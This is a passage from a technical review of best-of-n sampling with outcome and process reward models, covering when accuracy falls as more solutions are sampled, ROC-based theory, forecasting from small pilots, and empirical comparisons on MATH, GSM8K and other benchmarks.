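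It is harder to judge how well PPO results were predicted, because accuracy after PPO varied only from 26.0% to 30.2% across the ten reward models tested with this policy. The designs that best predicted the degree of overoptimization were also not the best at predicting PPO accuracy. PRMs take the top two places in the table, but this is not a fair comparison of process and outcome supervision because the other models are general-purpose preference models, not ORMs trained on final answers.

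### How many samples a reliable curve needs

Reading a peak off an accuracy curve means picking the highest of all the measured points. If several points have nearly the same true accuracy, one of them will look best by chance. Ordinary error bars cover one point at a time and don't account for this selection. A safe claim about the peak needs an error band that covers the whole curve at once.

A confidence band for the whole curve of accuracy against the number of samples, n, takes far more samples than the curve itself. Sarkar and Baichoo calculated how many answers each requires for 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with n from 1 to 64. Sampling 64 answers per question, or 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of every point. A standard method needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that every estimate is within 3.1 percentage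 points of the true value.

They reduced the number of answers needed to 79,133. At n = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is right comes from differences between questions. An experimenter who only needs the curve for a fixed list of questions can remove this variance by sampling every question equally often. In every round, their method draws two new sets of answers to each question and measures the remaining variance from how much the two sets disagree. The guarantee then covers only the questions on the list, and a claim about new questions needs a wider band.

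Part of the compute required also grows in proportion to the largest n. A rare wrong answer that outscores all others would hardly affect accuracy at small n but could greatly affect it at large n, so ruling out such answers requires many samples. Measuring accuracy therefore takes the most compute at large n, where overoptimization is most likely.

Sarkar and Baichoo also examined 217 sets of stored answers and scores, mostly from two Llama 3.1 models on tests including MATH500, with many different reward models. In half of the 185 sets they held back for their main test, accuracy was within 3.1 points of its best value by n = 10. In all 217 sets, accuracy at n = 64 was within 3.1 points of its best value up to that point. An experiment that stops at 64 samples is therefore likely to miss overoptimization, and an apparent peak at a smaller n, measured on a few hundred problems, may well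 be noise.

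## Why accuracy can fall when more solutions are sampled

Whether accuracy eventually falls as n grows depends on how often the very highest-scored solutions are right. Mistakes by the grader are not enough to cause a fall, because with many imperfect graders accuracy rises and then levels off.

### A grader that only accepts or rejects

The simplest imperfect grader gives no score and just accepts or rejects each solution. Suppose the policy solves a problem with probability p, and the grader accepts a right solution with probability t (the true-positive rate) and a wrong one with probability f (the false-positive rate). A sample is then right and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). If the system returns a random accepted solution, the chance that it is right is

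tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

More samples make it more likely that the grader accepts something, but they don't change the proportion of accepted solutions that are correct. Let s = tp + f(1 − p) be the chance that the grader accepts a given sample. If the system fails whenever the grader accepts nothing, accuracy with n samples is the ratio above times 1 − (1 − s)^n. Iyengar (2026) proves this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and notes that accuracy never decreases as n grows. Accuracy therefore rises toward the ratio but never exceeds it.

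The ceiling is lower on harder problems. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by t/f, whatever the problem. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that factor is 9, so the ceiling is 90% on a problem the policy solves half the time, 50% on one it solves 10% of the time, and 8% on one it solves 1% of the time. Even on the last problem, coverage goes to 100% as more solutions are sampled.

False positives limit accuracy much more than false negatives do. In the middle case, accepting every right solution would raise the ceiling only from 50% to 53%, while cutting f to 0.01 would raise it to 91%. *T1* (2025), a paper on small models that check their work with tools, proves that when a policy is right half the time, its best-of-n accuracy rises as a two-valued grader rejects wrong answers more reliably.

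The ceiling exceeds single-sample accuracy by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, so a grader with t = f does not improve accuracy. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) reaches an equivalent result by treating selection as moving probability from the policy's distribution to a better one. It compares the resulting distribution with the best one within a set distance of the policy. As that limit is relaxed, the shortfall from the best distribution first grows, then may shrink if t − f is large enough, and finally stays constant.

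Asking the grader again does not necessarily raise the ceiling on accuracy, because a grader that wrongly accepts a solution once tends to accept it again. Iyengar tested this on MATH-500 with eight language-model judges, one of which was chosen at random for each call. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate for right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ceiling rises only if true acceptances grow by a larger factor than false ones, and it fell on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges agreed less on wrong answers, and nine calls added 4.8 points of accuracy at n = 64.

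Even with this kind of grader, a system's net score can fall as it samples more if wrong answers are penalized. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which studies unit tests as graders of code, models a system that samples until the grader accepts a solution. In one setting, 58% of tasks are easy (87% of samples right) and 42% are hard (13% right), and the grader accepts every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Easy tasks usually end at the first attempt, so later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. As a result, 84% of solutions accepted at the first attempt are right, but only 42% of those accepted at the third. Overall accuracy still rises, from 56% with one attempt to 67% with up to three. But if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the net score is highest when the system gives up after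 two attempts.

### A grader with continuous scores

A reward model's scores can produce a real fall in accuracy. Let q(y) be the share of solutions with score y that are right. A solution with score y wins if the other n − 1 solutions all score lower, and their scores reveal nothing about whether this one is right. A winner with score y is therefore right with probability q(y), and

best-of-n accuracy = the average of q(y) over the distribution of the highest score.

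Increasing n raises the highest score but leaves q unchanged, so accuracy can fall only if solutions in some high score range are correct less often than those scored just below it. The selected solution comes roughly from the top 1/n of the policy's solutions, so each increase in n tests the reward model on a smaller and more extreme group.

For example, suppose that the top 0.1% of solutions by score are right 20% of the time, the next 9.9% are right 90% of the time, and the rest are right 30% of the time. All n samples miss the top group with probability 0.999^n, and all n fall in the bottom group with probability 0.9^n. Accuracy is therefore

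0.2(1 − 0.999^n) + 0.9(0.999^n − 0.9^n) + 0.3(0.9^n).

| n | Winner from top 0.1% | Winner from next 9.9% | Winner from the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90.0% | 36% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 64.1% | 34.9% | 68% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 20% |

Accuracy peaks at 86% with 43 samples. Beyond about 1,480 samples, selection does worse than taking a single sample at random.

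The highest-scoring solutions could be wrong because the reward model overrates a rare kind of mistake, such as a dropped minus sign. Random errors in the scores can also make accuracy fall if very large errors are common enough. Suppose each score is a fixed bonus for being correct plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a higher score always means a solution is more likely to be correct, and accuracy climbs towards 100% as more solutions are sampled. If extreme noise is far more common, as in a Cauchy distribution, the highest scores are almost entirely due to noise. Accuracy then rises, peaks and falls back towards that of a single sample. It can end up below that level only if wrong solutions are over-represented among the highest scores, as in the example.

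The comparison between ORMs and PRMs therefore depends on which makes fewer mistakes among its highest-scored solutions. Training on step labels could help a PRM give a low score to a polished solution with one false line. But a PRM may also overrate kinds of steps that were rare in its training data, and its average accuracy on steps doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Why ordinary tests miss the flaw

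In the example, a test set of 1,000 solutions would contain about one from the top group. A common measure of a grader is the AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines as the probability that a random right solution outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. If scores within each group are unrelated to correctness, the example's reward model has an AUROC of 0.616. If the top 0.1% were instead right 90% of the time, like the group below, the AUROC would rise only to 0.617, but accuracy at n = 10,000 would rise from 20% to 90%.

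Measuring the calibration of best-of-n winners separately would expose the problem. Calibration compares the predicted chance of being right with the actual frequency, and *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* reports it for both the winners and all solutions. If the reward model in the example predicted 95% for its top group, the error would be obvious among winners at n = 1,000 but would not show up in a random sample.

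A test that pools solutions to different problems can also overstate how well a grader chooses among solutions to the same problem, because the grader can do well on the test by giving higher scores to solutions to easy problems. Iyengar found this with a grader of software fixes on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The grader's AUROC was 0.79 across issues but 0.75 within them.

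### What the ROC curve determines

The same argument has a geometric form. The ROC curve of a grader plots the true-positive rate t against the false-positive rate f as the cut-off for acceptance moves from strict to lenient. Its slope at each point is the ratio of how common that score is among right solutions to how common it is among wrong ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that, for a given problem, this curve and the policy's single-sample accuracy p fully determine best-of-n accuracy:

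accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·n·∫ ψ(f)^(n−1) df, with ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f)).

Here ψ(f) is the share of solutions that score below the cut-off, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. A wrong solution at the cut-off wins if the other n − 1 all score below it, so the term after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong solution wins. For a perfect grader, the formula reduces to coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

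Under best-of-n, accuracy can fall as n grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that its slope increases somewhere from left to right. In the worked example, the slope is 0.45 for the top group, 16 for the next and 0.76 for the rest, so it increases after the top group.

Different parts of the curve matter at different n. At n = 2, the gain over a single sample is p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where A is the AUROC. An ordinary test thus determines best-of-2 accuracy exactly, once p is known. As n grows without limit, accuracy depends only on p and the slope at the origin, m:

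limit = mp / (mp + 1 − p).

This limit is the accept-or-reject ceiling with t/f replaced by m. It is 20% in the worked example. If some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit of accuracy as n grows cannot be predicted from results at small n. For any reward model whose accuracy tends to less than 100%, and any number of samples already tested, there are two other possible reward models whose accuracy curves match the first arbitrarily closely up to that number, with one tending to 0% and the other to 100%. If the ROC curve is assumed to be concave, accuracy cannot fall, but it could still level off or keep rising to 100%.

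Experiments tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both policies and graders, with the graders rating answers from 0 to 10. For individual GSM8K questions, ROC curves estimated from 1,000 sampled solutions predicted accuracy closely. Accuracy was measured on the same solutions, so the match confirms the formula but doesn't test whether it can predict accuracy on new ones. On one question, best-of-n accuracy was almost identical for different graders up to n = 3 and then diverged. On GSM8K as a whole, graders with 4 and 32 billion parameters performed the same at small sample counts but noticeably differently at larger ones.

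The large-n limit also applies to rejection sampling, which draws solutions until one passes a score cut-off. Dorner and colleagues show that reinforcement learning on an accept-or-reject reward approaches the same distribution as rejection sampling as the penalty for moving away from the original policy shrinks to zero. So in theory, the slope at the origin could limit training as well as selection if the reward model and its cut-off stay fixed.

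### Averages over easy and hard problems

These results apply to individual problems, but published curves average over many problems. Averaging can create a peak that no single problem has, or hide a peak that half the problems have. The table shows two invented benchmarks, each split equally between two kinds of problem.

The first benchmark contains easy and hard problems. The policy solves the easy ones half the time, and the reward model ranks every correct solution to them above every wrong one. On the hard problems, the 1% of solutions that the reward model scores highest are all wrong, and 30% of the rest are correct. The second benchmark combines the worked example above with problems that the policy solves once in 1,000 attempts. The reward model makes no mistakes on these added problems.

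| n | Easy | Hard | Average, first benchmark | Worked example | Rarely solved | Average, second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 40% | 36% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 10 | 100% | 27% | 64% | 68% | 1% | 35% |
| 100 | 100% | 11% | 55% | 83% | 10% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 46% | 63% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 20% | 100% | 60% |

In the first benchmark, easy problems only improve and hard ones only get worse, but the average peaks because the easy ones stop improving before the hard ones stop getting worse. In the second, the average rises throughout, even though accuracy collapses on half the problems. If the average falls, as Cobbe and colleagues measured beyond 400 samples, accuracy must be falling on some problems, but it can also fall on some while the average rises.

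Majority voting can produce the same kind of peak without any reward model. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis et al., 2024) found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on high-school physics questions rose and then fell as votes were added. Extra votes raise accuracy on questions where the model's most common answer is right and lower it on the others. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model is right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Accuracy is 70.0% with one vote, 72.4% with three and 72.2% with five, and then declines towards 60%.

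Chen and colleagues give a theorem for when this happens, but its condition on the share of easy questions is reversed. With these two success rates, the theorem predicts that accuracy peaks only if fewer than 40% of the questions are easy. Accuracy actually falls from the start in that case, and it peaks when more than 40% are easy.

A few samples per problem cannot fully determine the mixture. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that two sets of yes-or-no questions can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation between two answers to a question, yet differ in how voting accuracy changes as more answers are sampled.

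### Forecasting accuracy from a small pilot

Iyengar's October 2026 paper turns this theory into a forecasting method. For selection by highest score, the method groups scores into ordered bins. If R(b) is the share of solutions in bin b or lower, the winner comes from bin b with probability R(b)^n − R(b − 1)^n. Best-of-n accuracy is the sum, over all bins, of this probability times the share of solutions in the bin that are right. This extends the calculation in the worked example to any number of groups. Iyengar estimates the shares from a small labelled pilot, computes the accuracy for each problem, and averages the results.

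Differences in difficulty between problems can greatly reduce coverage. Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage at n = 10 if all problems were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

The method was tested on MATH and programming problems with a simulated grader that accepted or rejected each solution. It used 32 samples per problem to forecast accuracy for up to 8,192 samples. Its average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law fitted to the same 32 samples, which predicted that accuracy would keep rising after it had levelled off. This test favoured the method because the simulated grader behaved much as the formula assumes. When real unit tests replaced the simulated grader on programming problems, the method's advantage over the power law shrank to 0.6 points.

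The method did worse on selection by highest score, where overoptimization can occur. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar used six attempts per issue to forecast results for up to 16. The average error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the power law. The forecast was very sensitive to the highest scores. At n = 16, it was 2.4 points too high with the observed tails of the score distribution and 7.4 points too low with normal-distribution tails. A small pilot contains few of the solutions that determine accuracy at large n, so the forecast can be wrong even though the formula is exact.

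The formula also assumes that candidates are independent given the problem. This holds for separate samples from one policy, but would not hold for solutions written as revisions of one another. The estimates also apply only to one policy paired with one grader. For 16 of 19 reward models on MATH-500, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter policy passed a fixed score cut-off more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter policy. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the cut-off for each policy so that 90% of its right answers passed.

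### The claim that step error sets the best number of samples

A June 2026 paper offers a much simpler rule for PRMs. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, state that the best number of samples, which they call K, is 1/ε rounded up, where ε is the share of steps that the PRM misjudges. A PRM that is wrong about 5% of steps would then work best with 20 samples. The rule comes from their upper bound on the best-of-K error rate,

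(1 − p)^K + Kε(1 − p)^(K−1) + ½K(K − 1)ε².

The analysis assumes that the K solutions are independent and that each is right with the same probability p. It describes the PRM's mistakes with a single average, ε, which ignores how many steps a solution has and where in the score range the mistakes occur. The selection rule picks the solution with the highest total of step scores. As written, those scores are probabilities that a step is *incorrect*, so the rule would favour bad solutions, which is presumably a slip.

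The rule does not follow from the bound, and the paper does not prove it. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the bound is lowest at K = 6, where it limits the error to 6%. At K = 20, it limits the error only to 48%. The last term alone is close to one half whenever K = 1/ε, so the bound guarantees very little at the K given by the rule. The actual error also may not be lowest where the bound is lowest.

The bound itself fails in a simple case. Suppose every solution has one step, half of all solutions are right, and the PRM judges everything correctly except for one solution in 1,000, which is wrong but gets the highest score. Then ε = 0.001 and the bound puts the error at no more than 0.5%, but best-of-100 fails whenever one of these solutions is sampled, which happens 9.5% of the time.

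Rahman and Alsharari's experiments don't test the rule either. Given their PRM's average step accuracy of 78.6%, the predicted optimum would be K = 5, but all their best-of-K results use K = 5, so they don't show whether accuracy is lower at other values.

ε alone does not determine where accuracy peaks. If the PRM in the one-step case gave those rare wrong solutions the same top score as right ones, with ties broken at random, ε would still be 0.001. But the PRM would then act as an accept-or-reject grader, and accuracy would level off at about 99.8% instead of falling towards zero.

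## Outcome and process reward models compared at large n

Step labels protect against overoptimization only if they make a reward model's highest scores more reliable. In the two early comparisons of ORMs and PRMs, Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference on grade-school problems, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one on competition problems.

### Grade-school problems with 96 samples

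Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems from a policy with 70 billion parameters. Majority voting gave wrong answers to 22.3% of the problems, selection with the ORM to 14.8%, and selection with the PRM to 14.1%. The two reward models differ by about nine problems, which could easily be chance. The PRM's small lead in sound reasoning is no more certain. The share of right answers with a wrong step was 0.6% for the ORM and 0.5% for the PRM if both raters had to call a step wrong, and 8.3% and 6.5% if one was enough.

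The training data were also very unequal. The ORM learned from about 680,000 solutions. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters and learned from 1,560 more solutions with step labels, so the experiment measures what a few step labels add to an ORM. Poor step labels, which a heuristic set by matching intermediate numbers, gave an error of 15.9%, worse than the ORM's.

This experiment could not have revealed much overoptimization because it used weighted voting. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, so one overrated solution rarely decides the result. The winners' scores remained informative at n = 96. When the system declined to answer the 30% of problems with the lowest-scored winners, the PRM's error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, and the ORM's error also fell roughly fivefold. Part of that reduction must come from recognizing hard problems, which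 is easier than choosing among solutions to the same problem.

### Competition problems with 1,860 samples

Lightman and colleagues used far more samples and harder problems. They built the policy and both reward models from GPT-4 and sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, equivalent to 6.5 nats of selection. Selecting solutions with the PRM solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM had the highest accuracy at every n, and its lead widened as n grew.

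At the largest n, the gap between the two reward models is 29 problems. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, even if the models had disagreed on 100 problems. The gap's growth is more informative than its final size, because it suggests that the PRM's advantage was greatest among the few highest-scored solutions.

Lightman and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty gives more direct evidence about overoptimization than the relative height of the two overall curves, since both could keep rising. They divided the problems into fifths by how often the policy solved them. On the easiest fifth, the ORM's accuracy decreased slightly as n grew, while the PRM's held up on the same samples. A flaw in the grader should be most visible on easy problems, because nearly every small batch already contains a right solution and further samples add little except more chances for a wrong solution to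 score highest. On hard problems, the gain in coverage could hide the same flaw. The evidence favours the PRM, but a fifth of the test set is only 100 problems and the decrease was small.

In one of their examples, the policy simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° correctly in about one attempt in a thousand, or about two solutions in the pool, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. In another, the PRM missed an error in a probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The solution counted five favourable outcomes in 30, one for each colour, and answered 1/6. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved when he draws, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3. The incorrect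 step looks like a routine count, and a grader that checks each step can accept it.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the reward models on three recent Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and on recent AMC mathematics competitions. The policy could not have seen any of these in training. The table gives the share of problems solved with 100 samples.

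| Exam | Problems | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM beat both the ORM and majority voting on every exam. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams and scored higher overall only because of the AMC. Its weakness on the AP exams could come from unfamiliar material or from overoptimization. Results at smaller n would help distinguish these explanations, since an ORM that is simply poor at judging chemistry answers should also do poorly with five samples.

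### Step labels or hard examples

Besides its step labels, the large PRM had an advantage in how its training data was chosen. Lightman and colleagues collected most of the data in ten rounds. In each round they sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with the current PRM, sent the highest-scored wrong ones to annotators, and retrained the PRM on the new labels. Best-of-n selection would have wrongly chosen these solutions, so the procedure is close to direct training against overoptimization. Only 13% of the solutions from these rounds reached the right answer.

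The ORM had no such training. It learned from 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times larger but not selected for convincing mistakes. Lightman and colleagues tried adding the PRM's training solutions to the ORM's, which did not help, but they had selected for wrong solutions that the PRM scored highly. The matching experiment would collect the wrong solutions that the *ORM* scored highest, label them as wrong, and retrain the ORM on them over ten rounds.

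Human labels were too expensive for a controlled version of the comparison, so Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM to supervise smaller models, which were pretrained with about 200 times less compute. A step counted as wrong if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three series of reward models on the same solutions.

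| Supervision | Label for a solution with a wrong answer | Label for an unsound solution with a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, from the large PRM | Steps labelled up to the first error | Steps labelled up to the first error |
| Outcome, from the large PRM | Wrong | Wrong |
| Outcome, from the final-answer check | Wrong | Right |

The first two rows show the labels given when the large PRM notices the error. With best-of-500 selection, step labels gave the highest accuracy at every training set size. Outcome labels from the large PRM came next, clearly ahead of labels from the final-answer check.

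All three series used the same randomly sampled solutions, so the advantage of step labels cannot come entirely from choosing hard examples. It also can't come only from unsound solutions that the final-answer check marks as right, because step labels also beat outcome labels from the large PRM. Those two series had the same teacher, but only the step labels identified where the first error was.

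The experiment is less conclusive about overoptimization. Lightman and colleagues compared the accuracy of the three series, and a reward model that is more accurate at n = 500 can still be no less likely to decline at larger n. The teacher had also learned from ten rounds of hard examples and may have passed on some of what it learned through its labels, so human labels on random solutions might not produce the same advantage.

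It is also debatable which kind of outcome label makes the fairer baseline. Lightman and colleagues prefer labels from the large PRM because they think MATH exaggerates the problem of right answers from bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) supports them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared solutions to MATH-500 problems with reference solutions, the answer and the reasoning were almost always both right or both wrong, for every policy tested. However, human readers have found that language-model graders miss many unsound solutions. If mismatches between answer and reasoning really are rare, checking the final answer gives outcome labels nearly as good as a careful grader's, at least on problems of this difficulty.

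A separate small-scale experiment measured how much hard examples help. Lightman and colleagues trained a weak PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more for each problem. They then chose training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring wrong ones and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. Judging by the slopes of the trends for chosen and random solutions, this selection made step labels about 2.6 times as data-efficient, so 77 chosen solutions per problem would match about 200 random ones. The largest set of chosen solutions fell slightly short of the trend, perhaps because it took 200 of only 1,000 candidates per problem and so lacked variety.

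They also tried retraining the weak PRM as labels came in, as they had with the large one. The process was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. There is therefore controlled evidence for step labels and for choosing hard examples once, but not for the repeated rounds used to train the large PRM. How much each contributed to the 29-problem gap is unknown.

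The small-scale results offer an explanation for the disagreement with Uesato and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues note that, on their trend lines, a small amount of step supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly what Uesato and colleagues compared on GSM8K. Step supervision did better when the numbers of step and outcome labels were equal.

### Reward models from 2025 and 2026

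Later PRMs mostly learned from rollouts or from a language model's judgments, and they outperform outcome-trained models less consistently. Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared an ORM and a PRM, each with 72 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. Each reward model chose among 64 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy. The ORM averaged 60.5%, the PRM 59.2%, and majority voting 56.3%.

The ORM leads only because of the 2024 AIME, a benchmark of 30 problems. It solved four more of them than the PRM, which adds over two points to its lead in the unweighted average of six scores. Without the AIME, the PRM would lead by about a point. On MATH500, the PRM scored 87.8% and the ORM 82.0%, a gap as large as the one between GPT-4's reward models at n = 1,860.

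Model size mattered more than the source of the step labels. Among three 7-billion-parameter PRMs from the same group, the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels averaged 54.9%, the one trained on human labels averaged 55.2%, and the one trained on labels that rollouts and a judge agreed on averaged 56.1%. All three did slightly worse than a majority vote.

A comparison at several values of n is more informative about overoptimization. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had every grader choose from the same pool. The table shows accuracy in percent. The models they class as outcome reward models are labelled preference models in the table because they learned from preferences between whole responses.

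| Reward model | Kind | MATH500, n = 32 | 64 | 128 | GSM8K, n = 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | Preference | 45.6 | 48.8 | 46.6 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | Preference | 54.4 | 55.2 | 53.8 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| InternLM2-20B-RM | Preference | 54.0 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Preference | 50.0 | 52.0 | 50.8 | 88.4 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
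| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Preference | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 94.5 | 94.7 | 95.4 |
| Skywork-PRM | PRM | 61.6 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-PRM | PRM | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.6 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | PRM | 38.8 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 70.0 | 66.3 | 62.5 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | PRM | 36.0 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 66.0 | 62.1 | 57.5 |

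Accuracy with both EurusPRM models fell at every increase in n on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, it fell by 7.5 and 8.5 points between n = 32 and n = 128, or about 100 problems for each model, far more than chance would explain. GSM8K accuracy also fell by 4.5 points with GRM-Gemma-2B and by 2.1 points with Starling-RM-34B. With Math-Shepherd's PRM, accuracy was steady on these two benchmarks but fell from 43.1% to 39.3% on problems from Chinese college entrance exams. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret, especially since the pool contains only one group of 128 solutions per problem.

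Models that score steps thus have both the two clearest gains on MATH500 and the two worst declines, so scoring each step evidently does not prevent overoptimization. The EurusPRM models are a poor test of step supervision because they build on a method for getting step scores without step labels. Math-Shepherd's PRM is a better test, and its decline shows that a PRM trained on rollout labels can also get worse. The PRMs' large lead over the preference models on MATH500 doesn't show that scoring steps helps, because several of the PRMs specialize in mathematics and the preference models do not.

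The most accurate grader on MATH500 was trained on outcome labels. Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to check solutions in writing. It plans a list of checks, carries them out forward from the problem and backward from the answer, and can run short Python programs. They rewarded the model for correctly judging whether a solution was right, and used no labels on individual steps. On MATH500, its accuracy rose from 73.8% at n = 32 to 76.2% and then 79.0% at n = 128. On GSM8K, it stayed near 93%, below Qwen's PRM.

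Part of this success comes from a newer base model, which reached 72.4% at n = 128 when used as a judge without extra training. Python contributed little, since accuracy without it was still 77.4%. The result suggests that a grader can learn to check steps from outcome labels if it writes out its checks. Checking this way takes about 8,300 tokens per solution, or over a million to choose among 128 solutions.

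Khalifa and colleagues found the opposite about labels for a similar kind of grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 65,000 written checks that agreed with the human label on every step, and another on 128,000 checks whose final verdict matched whether the solution's final answer was correct. The copy trained on step-filtered checks was much better at guiding a search through MATH-500 solutions, despite having about half the data. Filtering by outcome keeps checks that reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. Zhang, Fu and colleagues followed their filtering with reinforcement learning and used a stronger base model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

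Results are similar at smaller sample counts. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared a preference model with a PRM for choosing among 32 solutions, using two policies and three mathematics benchmarks. The PRM was more accurate in five of the six combinations. The largest difference in its favor was on MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, where it reached 62% against the preference model's 47%. The preference model was more accurate on MATH with Qwen2.5 3B, at 65% against 61%. With both kinds of reward model, accuracy stopped improving at around 30 samples, while coverage kept growing.

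To find the reason, Li and colleagues examined the wrong solutions that scored highest. These solutions usually gave rare answers, often ones that appeared fewer than five times among all the samples for a problem. They propose that reward models learn from common mistakes and misjudge unusual ones, which larger samples are more likely to include. This fits the theory of overoptimization well, but the evidence lacks a baseline, because if a policy's wrong answers are widely scattered, a wrong solution picked at random will usually have a rare answer too. Li and colleagues also counted more switches from right to wrong choices as n grew, but since accuracy stayed flat, about as many must have gone from wrong to right.

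All of these comparisons stop at 128 samples or fewer, or at most 3.9 nats. Performance with the ORM of Cobbe and colleagues peaked at 400 samples, or 5.0 nats, so a similar peak would lie outside the range of these comparisons. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1,024 samples with recent models, but they too compared PRMs with general-purpose preference models. The 2023 experiments with GPT-4 therefore remain the most informative test of outcome and process supervision at large n, even though the models are long out of date.

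### Solutions unlike the training data

Reward models often have to score solutions from policies newer than the ones that produced their training data. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) trained an ORM and two kinds of PRM on one policy's solutions, then used them to choose among solutions from stronger policies. In one test, the ORM's performance dropped, while the PRMs still gave gains, though smaller ones than before. In another, on MATH, all three improved on the new policy's single-answer accuracy of 66.2%. This is some evidence that PRMs transfer better to new policies, but their advantage varies with the policy.

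PRMs can also fail outside the subject they were trained on. Khalifa and colleagues trained a discriminative PRM on all of PRM800K and applied it to 86 graduate-level physics questions. Its accuracy dropped substantially at n = 32, even with weighted voting, and ended 8 percentage points below that of their generative PRM, a gap of about seven questions. The generative PRM was also trained only on mathematics, so its advantage probably comes from the reasoning ability of the underlying model. However, its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so it behaves more like a binary grader, which is a weakness at large n.

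The arrival of reasoning models affects PRMs more than any other change. These models write long solutions in which they try approaches, express doubt and backtrack. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs with seven language models. The PRMs improved the results of ordinary instruction-tuned mathematics models, but they did not help reasoning models and sometimes made their results worse.

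To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's internal activity into separate features. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as whitespace, punctuation and unusual characters, rather than mathematical content. Some features may influence the score more than others, so the PRM may rely on formatting less than the 80% figure suggests. But a grader that relies on formatting at all is likely to misjudge a policy with a different style. The same PRM performed best on GSM8K in the comparison by Zhang, Fu and colleagues, which used solutions from an instruction-tuned model.

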